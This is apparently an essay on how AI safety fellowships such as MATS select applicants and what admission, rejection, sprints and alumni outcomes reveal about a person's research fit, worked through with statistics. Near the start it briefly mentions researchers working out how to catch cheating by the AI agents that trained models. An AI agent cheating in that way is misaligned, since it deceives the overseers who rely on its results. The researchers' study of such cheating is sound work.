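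Programs could directly test how well fellows check results by giving each of them the same ten agent-written results, some with known flaws. They would have to count false alarms as well as flaws found, since a fellow who distrusted everything would catch every error. The test would take a day or two and would show more about a fellow's checking than a finished paper would.

Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so the experiment with the agents was fellowship work. The agents trained the models, while the researchers chose which failures to study, built the measurements and worked out how to catch cheating. Such projects test a fellow's judgment much better than projects in which she only has to improve a score somebody else has defined.

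### Can anyone grade research taste?

If mentors can learn less about a fellow from her execution, they have to rely more on her choice of questions, and researchers often disagree about which questions are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to compare research proposals written by an AI model. Before discussing the proposals, two researchers agreed on which of two was better only 53 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

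We can convert this into a correlation to compare it with mentor ratings. If both judges' scores follow bell curves and they agree on a share *a* of the pairs, then

$$r = \sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

Agreement of 53 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, far below the 0.48 suggested earlier for two mentors rating the same fellow. Some of the disagreement probably arose because one model wrote all the proposals in a set to answer the same question, so they may have been about equally good. The researchers also had little time, which a reader of *TASTE* estimated at about ten minutes per proposal. A mentor who has discussed a project for weeks should judge it more reliably.

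Researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague and felt strongly confident agreed 68 percent of the time. Strongly confident researchers had already agreed 59 percent of the time before discussion, and with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, the difference could be chance. After discussion, researchers felt strongly confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, so a program that counted only those judgments could not assess most fellows' choices.

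Researchers agree more often when one proposal is clearly stronger. Baig and colleagues selected 92 such pairs and estimated that other researchers agreed with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best AI model they tested, Fable 5, got 60 percent. The models hadn't discussed the proposals with anyone, so their scores may understate what they could do. But the gap suggests that choosing between safety proposals still tests a person more than running the experiments does. Because researchers agree more on clear cases, the engineer should take it seriously if her mentor thinks her question is clearly bad. If he only mildly prefers another one, a second mentor could easily disagree.

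A written exercise that applicants complete alone isn't a safe alternative, because a high score can't show whether the applicant's own taste produced it. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS gave some applicants a test of research taste in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Some of the flagged applicants may have had good taste anyway, and strong answers may have attracted more suspicion.

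A mentor can find out more by talking to the fellow about decisions she has made. Each time the project changes direction, the engineer could help by noting whether the idea came from her, her mentor or an agent, and what she expected to happen next.

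## What happens when a program is built as a trial?

Most mentors can question a fellow about her decisions only after admitting her. Neel Nanda watches about 32 people do research before admitting about eight of them to his MATS stream. In 2025 he was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had supervised more than 30 papers by MATS fellows.

In the round that opened in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then had up to two more hours to summarize their findings. Nanda wanted them to test a hypothesis, give the evidence for and against it and, ideally, teach him something new. He encouraged them to use AI models because he wanted to see how well they would do with the tools they would have as researchers.

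The best 32 or so entered a paid, five-week exploration phase online. For the first three weeks they worked part time, reading papers, going to talks and working together on projects that lasted a few days. They spent the last two weeks on a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose the final eight largely on the results. Those eight went to Berkeley for 12 weeks to write papers, still in pairs, and each pair met with him for an hour and a half a week.

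The engineer could apply over two weekends and might need to take leave only for the sprint. On the invented figures used earlier, where ten more years in her career are worth 10, she would lose about 0.1 even if she spent five full weeks away from it, compared with 0.25 for a three-month fellowship. She could also keep her job until she knew the result. But Nanda warns that people with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time. Most events run from 5 to 8 p.m. in Britain, which is the working morning in California.

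The design did not change in 2026. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same numbers of places and the same five weeks. The main difference was that fellows had about eleven weeks' notice before the research phase, instead of fewer than nine. In the earlier round, they heard on 6 November about a phase starting on 5 January. In the next, they heard in mid-March about one starting on 1 June.

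### What the trial adds

A staged trial lets many more people try the work than a mentor could supervise for three months. It also lets the mentor compare them under similar conditions. Everyone in the sprint has the same two weeks and the same judge, so Nanda doesn't have to wonder whether one candidate had a more generous mentor than another.

We can estimate how much this helps from the illustrative shares used earlier, in which lasting differences between people made up 40 percent of the variation in twelve-week results, and mentor, match, project and chance made up 15 percent each. Chance would matter about six times as much in two weeks as in twelve, but the differences between mentors would disappear. The reliability of a sprint result would then be

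$$\frac{40}{40 + 15 + 15 + 90} = 0.25$$

and its correlation with lasting ability would be the square root of that, 0.5. If a mentor takes a share *p* of the candidates, and the results correlate with ability at *r*, the average ability of those chosen exceeds the group's average by

$$\frac{r\,\varphi(z)}{p}$$

standard deviations, where *φ(z)* is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. For the best quarter, this comes to about 0.6. That is a useful gain over picking eight of the 32 at random, but Nanda would still turn down about half of the eight ablest people. He would do somewhat worse if he could judge only what each pair produced together. He says himself that his assessments of applicants are very noisy.

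The trial may also find people whom a general screen would miss. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, from the same unsigned collection as the mentor ratings, follows 23 of Nanda's trainees through the general application process for summer 2026. Fourteen failed the central screen, but eight of those 14 were on at least one stream's ranked list of people it wanted. Streams ranked 13 of the 23 (57 percent), compared with 19 percent of the applicants who reached the final stage for empirical research.

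The analysis can't establish whether the stream that ranked them was Nanda's own. If he ranked exactly eight people and all of them were in this group, other streams ranked five of the remaining 15. That is a third, which is still above 19 percent, but 15 people are far too few to show much.

### What happens to the people he turns down

In MATS 8.0, the summer 2025 cohort, five people who did not advance past the exploration phase found other MATS mentors through it. Nanda also helped eight to ten of those who did not advance, possibly including some of the same five, write papers based on their sprints. If about 32 people took part that time too, about 24 did not advance, and between 9 and 16 of them left with neither a mentor nor help with a paper, depending on how far the two groups overlapped.

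Nanda also reports that the median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. All these figures come from his own announcement, which was meant to attract applicants. He doesn't say how many people answered, or whether those he turned down rated the phase lower than those he accepted. The rating also covers everything people got from the phase, including training and contacts, so it doesn't show how much they learned about their fit.

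Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, plans to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't get to work with, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. This makes the trial more valuable to the engineer, because Conmy could mentor her even if Nanda doesn't.

People who didn't advance have also described the phase as worthwhile. The fellow in *SERI MATS* investigated how a language model retrieves facts and wasn't very satisfied with the results, but still called it a great experience and hoped to reach the research phase next time. Jay Bailey, a trainee in the winter of 2022-23, says in a testimonial that Rocket and colleagues quote that the process helped him understand whether he wanted to pursue interpretability long term. The trial alone didn't settle the question, though, since he decided against interpretability only after a longer project. He later moved to evaluations.

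In the winter of 2023-24, 14 people joined the training as auditors, knowing that they could not advance. They could also have done the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none did. They evidently thought the training was worth their time even with no chance of a place. They were apparently unwilling to do the sprint's two weeks of full-time research on the same terms, although they would have learned the most about their fit from it.

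### Rivalry and uncertain plans

Participants in the exploration phase know that three out of four of them will not advance. Nanda says that participants are generally kind and cooperative, but that some find the competition very stressful. If the engineer starts to dread the work in week five, she may dislike interpretability or being compared with 31 other people. A calmer fellowship would give her better evidence about which it is.

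She also has to choose a partner from her rivals. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter of 2023-24, the pairs Nanda accepted continued their sprint projects in the research phase. A strong partner would therefore improve her chances, even if the partner made all the difficult decisions and she learned little about her own judgment. The competition also makes a safe project even more tempting than in an ordinary fellowship.

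The harm to people's plans was worse when they didn't know the odds. In 2023 a reader of a MATS announcement objected to its statement that fellows would move from training to research "by default". The reader had heard that many people set aside their summer for the program and learned only near the end of training that they could not continue, too late to arrange anything else. Another commenter replied that most mentors did not plan to reduce their number of fellows and that Nanda was the main exception. The reader accepted that the stories might have come from Nanda's recent winter stream.

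Nanda now announces the odds in advance. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, people who don't get through receive $4,800 for their time and an invitation to reapply. But applicants still have to plan around a place they probably won't get. For summer 2026, they heard around 12 January whether they had been accepted to the exploration phase, and MATS closed applications to its other streams on 18 January. Someone who had waited for Nanda's answer would have had less than a week to apply to another stream as a backup.

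### Who does well in a sprint?

People who work fast and already know the tools have an advantage in a two-week sprint. A bad cold could take up half of it. Someone who needs a month to understand a problem, but then understands it better than anyone else, would look much the same as someone who would never understand it. The three weeks of preparation help, but participants largely organize that time themselves because Nanda has limited time to divide among more than 30 people.

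In Nanda's defense, five of the eight fellows he took in MATS 8.0 had little interpretability experience, though they may have had plenty in related work. His four most recent cohorts at that point had 33 people, including ten machine learning PhD students, recent graduates and postdocs, and five former software engineers. Seven others were undergraduates, so people early in their careers do get in. But his figures don't separate the sprint results of people new to any kind of research from those of people new only to interpretability.

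A sprint is also a poor test of how well someone chooses a research question. Boyd Kane's team spent as long finding a project as Nanda's whole exploration phase lasts. A pair with two weeks to finish has to settle on a question almost at once, and will rarely find out whether a different one would have led further.

### Why the extension phase separates people weakly

All MATS fellows who want to stay for the extension go through a second selection. By then they have done most of a fellowship, so the selectors have far more evidence than a two-week sprint provides. But MATS accepts roughly 80 percent of those who apply for the extension, so acceptance is weak evidence of personal fit.

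Suppose the judgment is as reliable as a twelve-week result under the illustrative shares, and so has a correlation of 0.63 with ability. By the formula above, the fellows who got into the extension would average only about 0.2 standard deviations above all the applicants. Choosing the top quarter by their results in a sprint, which are less reliable, would select people about 0.6 above average. The few fellows MATS rejected from the extension would average about 0.9 below, so rejection could be a serious warning if MATS had based it only on ability.

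Admission to the extension has also depended on money. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, MATS considered a mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and whether the fellow had found outside funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, a major source of grants for this work, funded 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. The *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that MATS, and probably funders too, will ask for the mentor's endorsement and usually defer to it. The endorsement, grade and funding may therefore all reflect the mentor's opinion. MATS now describes the extension as funded, so money may matter less than it did.

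The fellows who never apply are harder to interpret. In that cohort, 50 of 63 fellows applied and 36 got in. Some of the 13 who didn't apply probably had jobs or degrees to go to, since nearly half the cohort were students. Others may have found that they didn't like research, or guessed that their mentor wouldn't endorse them. So both the clearest successes and the clearest failures of the fit test could be among these 13, whom the acceptance rate leaves out.

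Almost all fellows now seem to apply for the extension. If about 75 percent of fellows continue and MATS accepts 80 percent of applicants, then about 94 percent apply. Fellows have a good reason to apply even if they haven't decided whether research suits them. In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, Kane calls the extension "the perfect time to look for a job" and says MATS is very happy for fellows to leave early if they find one. He suspects the extension is partly meant to keep fellows from having to take the first well-paid job they find, even one that advances AI capabilities.

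Almost all the fellows who took the extension in 2024 told MATS they did so because they were excited to continue research that had only just gained momentum, and nobody dropped out. Yet 16 of the 36 answered a survey near the end of the extension, and between 30 and 50 percent of those respondents questioned whether research roles suited them at all. By then they had spent ten weeks in the main program and up to four months in the extension.

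### When the employer runs the trial

Some organizations use fellowships to find staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned an eight-week fellowship with its Technical Governance Team for 2026, and named finding full-time hires as one of the program's main goals. The team studies how governments could halt or limit AI development, for example by checking how other countries use their AI chips. Fellows get $1,200 a week. They spend the first week in Berkeley, where they choose a project from the team's list or design their own, and the other seven carrying it out, mostly from home.

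MIRI wants to know whether someone would do well on its team and agenda, and better than the other candidates. It looks for people who care deeply about the risk of human extinction and can work alone for long stretches. The engineer wants to know whether the work suits her better than her job or a PhD. She might do excellent research at MIRI but not get an offer because the team had only one vacancy, or she might turn down an offer because she disagreed with the agenda.

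The same trial is also better evidence for the employer than for her. The employer compares candidates who all had the same supervisors and would go on working with them, while the engineer has to allow for the mentor and the match, as after any fellowship. On the illustrative shares, with chance mattering more in shorter trials, the reliability would be:

| Length of trial | For the employer: how would she do here? | For the fellow: how would she do elsewhere? |
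|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 8 weeks | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 12 weeks | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Even so, an employer might prefer the four-week work trials that some organizations suggested to MATS. Suppose an employer could try either four people for 12 weeks or 16 people for four weeks, then hire whoever did best. The person hired would be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average candidate after the long trials, and about 1.2 after the short ones. Each short trial is less accurate, but the employer has more people to choose from.

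The candidates would be worse off in most ways. Each would have one chance in 16 of getting the job instead of one in four, and those who missed out would have weaker evidence about their own fit. They would also have less time to produce research to show other employers. A short trial would suit the engineer if she wanted that particular job and could take four weeks' leave. If she were still deciding whether to do alignment research at all, she would learn more from a longer fellowship, even one with no job at the end.

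## What does being admitted or rejected say about fit?

The engineer can learn about her fit from a longer fellowship only if she gets into one, and most applicants don't. MATS accepted 33 percent of its applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave these figures in the comments on his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a full breakdown.

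| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The breakdown comes from the same unsigned collection of uncertain origin as the mentor ratings. According to the collection's summaries, about 600 people reached the mentors and about 120 got offers. The 600 is close to the breakdown's figure of 638 for the empirical track alone, but another analysis in the collection has 791 people in that group, so the tables are sometimes inconsistent with each other too.

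Admission depends on the competition as well as the applicant. Suppose the engineer is better than 84 percent of applicants every year. If MATS selected perfectly, she would have got a place in 2022 and missed one by a wide margin in 2025, with no change in her fit. The competition can also ease. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications fell from 1,184 to 878 between two successive cohorts, then rose to 2,210 three cohorts later.

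### How much should a rejection change her mind?

When about 94 percent of applicants don't get an offer, a rejection is weak evidence of poor fit. Suppose one applicant in five would do well in alignment research, and MATS admits 15 percent of those applicants and 3.4 percent of the rest, or about 5.7 percent overall. An admitted applicant would then have a 52 percent chance of suiting the work, up from 20 percent, while a rejected applicant would still have an 18 percent chance. Even if MATS selected perfectly, a rejection would lower the chance only to 15 percent, because there would be places for fewer than a third of the suitable applicants.

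How far an applicant gets also matters. The first screen looked for people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, and nine in ten passed. Failing it is more of a warning than a later rejection, much like failing an easy project, although a language model judged applicants only on what they had written about themselves. 63 people made at least one stream's list but were waitlisted instead of getting an offer. Mentors had wanted to work with them, so missing out is almost no evidence against them.

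Most of the others who missed out did so between these two points. A central score removed 1,187 people before any mentor reviewed them. For empirical research, a language model graded applicants, weighting research skills at 50 percent, technical skills at 35 percent and soft skills at 15 percent. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* concludes that among applicants who reached the mentors, those with the lowest scores "essentially never get ranked". It recommends rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile of that group.

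The table in the same analysis contradicts this. Streams ranked 19 percent of the people in the lowest tenth by central score, compared with 38 percent in the highest. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 people whom streams chose. Some of the 33 had probably reached the mentors by a special route, such as Neel Nanda's trial. If so, mentors wanted people whom the central score alone would have kept out.

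People who apply again do better than newcomers. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2 percent of the 567 people who had applied before and 6.2 percent of the 1,633 who hadn't. MATS says the gap narrows substantially among those who reach the mentors, but it was still 26 percent to 15 percent in the empirical track. The engineer shouldn't conclude that applying again would more than double her chances, because people who had improved or come close the first time were probably more likely to try again. But an earlier rejection clearly doesn't rule somebody out.

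### A coding test that predicted admission

For several cohorts, MATS asked applicants to take a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission decisions and then with mentors' ratings of the people who got in. It measures the link with admission by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. A common rule of thumb, which Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) cite in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, is that a useful test needs at least 0.70.

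| MATS cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | -0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | -0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted who got in, but fellows' scores had no clear relationship with how well their mentors thought they did. MATS calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

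The link between coding test scores and admission is less impressive than it looks. Reviewers saw the scores, so the test may have predicted their decisions partly because they relied on it. The analysis also counts anyone caught cheating as scoring zero. Cheaters presumably seldom got in, which would raise the AUC without showing that coding skill matters.

The lack of a link with ratings is harder to interpret, because only people who were admitted have ratings. Similarly, height may have little to do with pay among professional basketball players, since nearly all of them are tall, but teams still have reason to consider height when choosing players.

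### How selection can hide a useful test

An example shows how large the effect can be. Let *X* be coding skill and *Z* some unrelated skill, such as judgment about experiments, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the two matter equally for performance:

$$\text{performance} = 0.4X + 0.4Z + \text{noise}$$

The noise is just large enough to give performance a standard deviation of 1 as well. Among all applicants, coding then correlates with performance at 0.40, which would make it a good test. Now let the program admit the top 5 percent on *X* + *Z*. Among the people who get in, the correlation is

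$$\frac{0.4\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + 0.4\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_{\text{performance}}} = \frac{0.4\,(0.57 - 0.43)}{0.75 \times 0.85} \approx 0.09$$

Part of the fall is due to range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the sample covers only a narrow part of the range. Few weak coders get in, so the standard deviation of coding skill falls from 1 to 0.75. That alone would lower the correlation from 0.40 to about 0.31.

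The rest arises because excellent coders can get in with ordinary judgment, but weak coders need excellent judgment. Coding and judgment are uncorrelated among applicants, but among fellows they correlate at -0.76. So a fellow who codes better than the others usually has worse judgment, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

A program with 70 fellows could not tell a correlation of 0.09 from zero, because the margin of error would be about 0.24 either way. It would need about a thousand fellows to do that reliably.

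If coding instead made no difference to performance but the program still selected on it, weak coders would get in only if their judgment was excellent. They would then do better on average than strong coders, and the correlation between coding and performance among fellows would be about -0.24. So if a useless test carries this much weight in admissions, we should expect a negative correlation rather than one near zero.

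The MATS data show signs of such a trade. Coding scores were almost unrelated to mentors' scores for domain skill or research execution. But they correlated with mission alignment at -0.29, -0.33 and -0.14 in the three cohorts, and with knowledge of AI safety at -0.18, -0.33 and +0.05. We would expect this if people with weaker coding scores got in because they knew and cared more about AI safety.

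### Was the coding test useless after all?

The example exaggerates how much MATS relied on coding. If MATS had selected that way, the coding test would have had an AUC of about 0.90, well above the actual 0.70 to 0.78. We can come closer with a general formula for a test's correlation with performance among the people who get in:

$$r' = \frac{r - k\rho q}{\sqrt{(1 - k\rho^2)(1 - kq^2)}}$$

Here *r* is the test's correlation with performance among all applicants, *ρ* is its correlation with the overall judgment that decides admission, and *q* is that judgment's correlation with performance. Selection removes a share *k* of the variation in that judgment. About one in nine of the applicants with a coding score got in, so *k* is about 0.83, and the AUCs imply that *ρ* is about 0.42. Nobody knows *q*, but 0.5 would be a good result for any selection process.

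On these figures, a test with a correlation of 0.40 among all applicants would have a correlation of about 0.27 among fellows. A correlation of 0.20 would fall to 0.03, and zero would fall to -0.21. The average over the three cohorts was -0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14. This suggests a correlation of about 0.10 among all applicants, though anything from zero to about 0.2 would fit. If MATS's overall judgment predicts performance less well than assumed, the best guess is closer to zero.

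So MATS may well be right to give the test less weight. It is probably a weak guide to how mentors will rate someone, but near-zero correlations among fellows don't show that coding skill is irrelevant. If the engineer does badly on a test like this, she should worry a little, mainly because reviewers may count it against her.

Another comparison replaces mentors' ratings with a five-hour research engineering task that MATS's megastream gave some of its applicants. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, 87 people's results on the task correlated at 0.15 with their coding scores and at 0.05 with their central scores, with a margin of error of about 0.22. All 87 had already passed several selection stages, and MATS expects the correlations would be higher among applicants in general.

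To find out more, MATS would need to observe people it would normally reject. It could give the five-hour task to 100 randomly chosen applicants before any screening. Or it could hide coding scores from reviewers for one round, so they couldn't weigh coding against other strengths except by inferring coding ability from the rest of the application. Tracking applicants rejected just below the cutoff would also help, although they would have no mentor ratings.

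MATS took a small step in this direction in summer 2026, when it let 14 applicants with coding scores in the top tenth go on to the mentors even though they had not passed on the central score. MATS reports that streams ranked five of them (36 percent), compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants who reached that stage. Fourteen people are too few to show a real difference, and being wanted by a mentor isn't the same as doing well. But if several of the five got places, their ratings would be informative.

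### How much does the whole application predict?

A coding score is only one part of an application. When MATS combined several parts to predict mentors' ratings, some of the apparent success was due to chance, because even a column of random numbers lines up with the ratings a little. The share of the variation that the predictors explain together is called R². With *k* useless predictors and *n* fellows, its average is

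$$R^2 \approx \frac{k}{n-1}$$

| MATS cohort | Fellows | Predictors (apparent) | R² | R² from random numbers | R² adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | -0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In the 7.0 cohort, the application predicted ratings no better than random numbers would. It predicted them better in the two later cohorts, which, unlike the 7.0 cohort, had scores from people who read the applications. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests four of those scores on their own: research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation for AI safety. Together they explain 16 percent of the variation in ratings among 86 fellows in one cohort and 18 percent among 59 in the next. Both figures fall to about 12 percent after the same adjustment.

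An R² of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, close to the 0.33 that Sackett and colleagues found for work sample tests. This correlation is respectable for someone reading an application, especially since range restriction must have lowered it. Simple counts of applicants' skills, made by a language model from their résumés, explained only about one percentage point more of the variance than random numbers did.

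MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports how well the central score for summer 2026 predicted whether a stream would rank an applicant. The AUC was 0.82 among everyone who applied in the empirical track, but 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is partly circular, because a low score usually kept people from reaching the mentors. The lower figure is affected by range restriction, because those who reached the mentors had a narrower range of scores. Neither figure measures how well people will do as fellows, since the summer 2026 cohort had no ratings yet.

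MATS therefore thinks an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. Because it has places for about 6 percent of applicants, many of its decisions are between people in that top fifth.

### Admissions scores in other programs

Yale's effective altruism group, whose members discuss how to do the most good, had the same problem with its introductory fellowship. The organizers interviewed applicants, scored them and generally admitted about 15 per round. They later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from dropping out to running the group. Over four rounds in 2019 and 2020, interview scores correlated with involvement at -0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and -0.07. The organizers concluded that their scores had not helped, and stopped recommending that other groups be selective.

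Readers objected that the organizers had left out everyone they rejected. The organizers replied that in the spring rounds they had interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them. But dropping the lowest third still removes about half of the variation in scores, and would reduce a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.29. The small samples are a bigger problem. For the spring 2019 round, the 95 percent interval for the correlation ran from -0.75 to 0.50, so the scores could have been anywhere from badly misleading to quite good.

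The organizers then planned to admit everyone above a basic standard, and in the next round they took everyone they interviewed. Because this kept low scorers in the program, the organizers could compare them with high scorers, which a program needs to do to settle the question.

The study by Brass and colleagues is far larger, with survey answers from 4,659 graduates of American programs that train doctors as researchers by combining a medical degree with a PhD. About 1,800 people apply to these programs each year and 700 enroll. Brass and colleagues also had the graduates' college grades, medical admission test scores and time between college and medical school. These measures did not predict how long people took to finish, whether they later worked somewhere suited to research or how much research they did there. Grades and test scores still did not predict later work when the researchers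 compared only the top and bottom fifths.

Brass and colleagues also had the admissions committees' overall scores for 593 people who had entered the programs at two universities. These scores, which took interviews into account, did not help predict which 70 people left without one or both degrees.

Range restriction is a weaker explanation here than at MATS. The programs admitted more than a third of applicants, and graduates' college grade averages ranged from 2.09 to 4.00. But committees may still have let strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another, since someone admitted with a 2.1 average must have had something else to offer. Brass and colleagues note that they studied only admitted students, so the results may not hold for future applicants. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes*, an earlier study at Vanderbilt University, found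 a similar lack of prediction and has the same limitation.

The outcomes also partly reflected graduates' choices. Brass and colleagues counted academia, government and the drug industry as good results and private practice as a poor one, and by that standard about 80 percent of graduates did well. Someone may leave research because they prefer treating patients, and their grades at 21 would reveal little about that. The number and prominence of the papers graduates published during the PhD did not predict their careers either. Wanting to continue the work is half of personal fit, and none of these measures seems to capture it.

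### What different directions look for

A rejection from MATS is also a judgment about fit for particular research directions. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by direction and estimates how each skill affected an applicant's chance of being on a stream's list. If we convert the results to odds ratios, a figure of 2 for a skill means that an applicant one standard deviation stronger in it had twice the odds of being on the list.

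| Skill | Interpretability | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

According to MATS's summary, control and oversight streams gave mathematics a strongly negative weight, but the weight in the table is slightly positive. The clearest difference is that mathematics mattered far more in interpretability than anywhere else.

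Suppose the engineer is one standard deviation above the other applicants in software engineering, one below in mathematics and average in everything else. Interpretability streams ranked 6.8 percent of their applicants, and control streams ranked 9.4 percent. Starting from those rates, her chance of being ranked would be roughly 2 percent in interpretability and 13 percent in control. If she applied only to interpretability streams, she could easily conclude from a rejection that she was a poor fit for alignment research, when the rejection mostly reflected her mathematics.

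These estimates are rough, because streams ranked only 41 people in interpretability and about 60 in each of the other two groups. They also show what mentors want rather than what makes a fellow do well, but mentors' preferences do decide who gets rejected.

The data in MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* are no evidence that individual mentors want different things, although directions probably do differ. The correlations between streams' rankings and the central score range from -0.60 to +0.88 across 25 streams, but 18 of those streams ranked fewer than ten people. If all 25 had followed the central score equally loosely, chance alone would have given the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.41, close to the actual 0.42.

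The central score can also keep applicants from mentors who would have wanted them. It gave mathematics a weight of 7 percent and machine learning engineering 17.5 percent. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that the weights that best match streams' choices are 23 percent for mathematics and zero for machine learning engineering. An applicant with strong mathematics and little engineering could have failed the central screen and never reached an interpretability mentor. But these weights predicted streams' choices only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.71 instead of 0.67, so this probably didn't happen to many people.

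Most applicants who reached the mentors seem to have applied in more than one direction. Rejection by interpretability, control and capability streams is stronger evidence of poor fit than rejection by one. But the three rejections aren't independent, because the mentors all saw the same application and each had only a few places. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, applicants start with a general application, but any additional evaluations depend on the tracks, streams and mentors they choose.

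### Better researchers or better applicants?

As places became harder to get, people began to disagree about whether MATS was finding better researchers. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS's side argued that the bar had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the median fellow's quality had obviously been falling for several cohorts. He said that by the end of the program, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival.

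Habryka's explanation is that MATS has become a target because it leads to machine learning jobs in industry, which are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world. People who want those jobs learn what the selectors reward and present themselves accordingly. On this view, a falling admission rate doesn't show that fellows are getting better, because the rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process.

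Kidd answered that technical ability had consistently increased, as measured by mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. He thought Habryka's claim about half of the fellows was wrong. Fellows probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier, but he considered that a good thing. He attributed what Habryka had noticed to a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors.

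The available ratings don't clearly support either side. Average ratings for MATS cohorts stayed close to 7.3, but perhaps only because mentors grade on a curve, and Kidd wrote before the cohort with the highest average began. Rising coding scores are also weak evidence, because the average will rise if reviewers favor high scorers and have more applicants to choose from, whether or not the new fellows are better researchers.

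Gaming alone would have to be extreme to make new fellows less able than earlier ones. Suppose ability and luck contributed equally to the variation in applicants' scores in 2022. Admitting the top 33 percent would then produce fellows about 0.8 standard deviations above the average applicant in ability. Now suppose that by 2025 applicants also differ in how well they have learned to impress selectors. Because MATS now takes only the top 4.3 percent, those differences would have to contribute more than five times as much variation as differences in ability for the new fellows to be no abler than the old ones.

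A change in who applies is more plausible. In 2022, few people outside a small community had heard of MATS, and those who applied had probably thought about AI risk for some time. If later applicants cared less about the problem, strict selection on technical skill would not make up for that. Habryka judged fellows partly on whether they understood and cared about the risk, and many mentors did not, so he and the mentors may have been describing different qualities. Habryka also said he didn't think MATS's selection was worse than random.

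The average may not be the most important figure anyway. Someone who took part in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts remembered more very weak people in the earlier one, but also more deeply impressive ones. Suppose early fellows averaged 0 in research ability with a standard deviation of 1.3, and recent ones average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. Then 2.7 percent of the early fellows would be above 2.5, compared with 1.4 percent of the recent ones. If a few exceptional people do most of the important work, the earlier cohorts could have been more valuable even with a lower average. This example relies on one person's memory and invented figures, but it shows how both sides could be right.

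Kidd suggested that mentors might value knowledge of strategy more as AI takes over running experiments. For now, an offer from an empirical stream is better evidence that someone can execute than that they can choose a good question. The engineer already has four years of evidence that she can execute, so an offer might mostly confirm what she knows.

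## Do alumni outcomes show that the test works?

Before accepting an offer, the engineer would probably look at what earlier fellows went on to do. According to MATS, 80 percent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10 percent have co-founded startups in the field. A fellowship could reach 80 percent even if no one learned anything from it about their fit, so the figure is not a pass rate, though she could easily read it as one.

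### Four ways to reach 80 percent

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 80 of them are working in AI safety two years later. The program may have picked people who were already on their way into the field. It may have taught them skills that employers need, or given them a line on a CV, some contacts and a reference. Or it may have tested them accurately, so that 80 found they suited the work and 20 found they didn't. These explanations differ in what would have happened to the same 100 people if the program had turned them away.

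| Explanation | What would have happened without the program |
|---|---|
| Selection | About 80 would have entered the field anyway |
| Training | Fewer would have entered, because they couldn't yet do the work |
| Credential | Fewer would have entered, though they could do the work just as well |
| Accurate testing | A similar number might have entered, but more of them would have been unsuited to the work |

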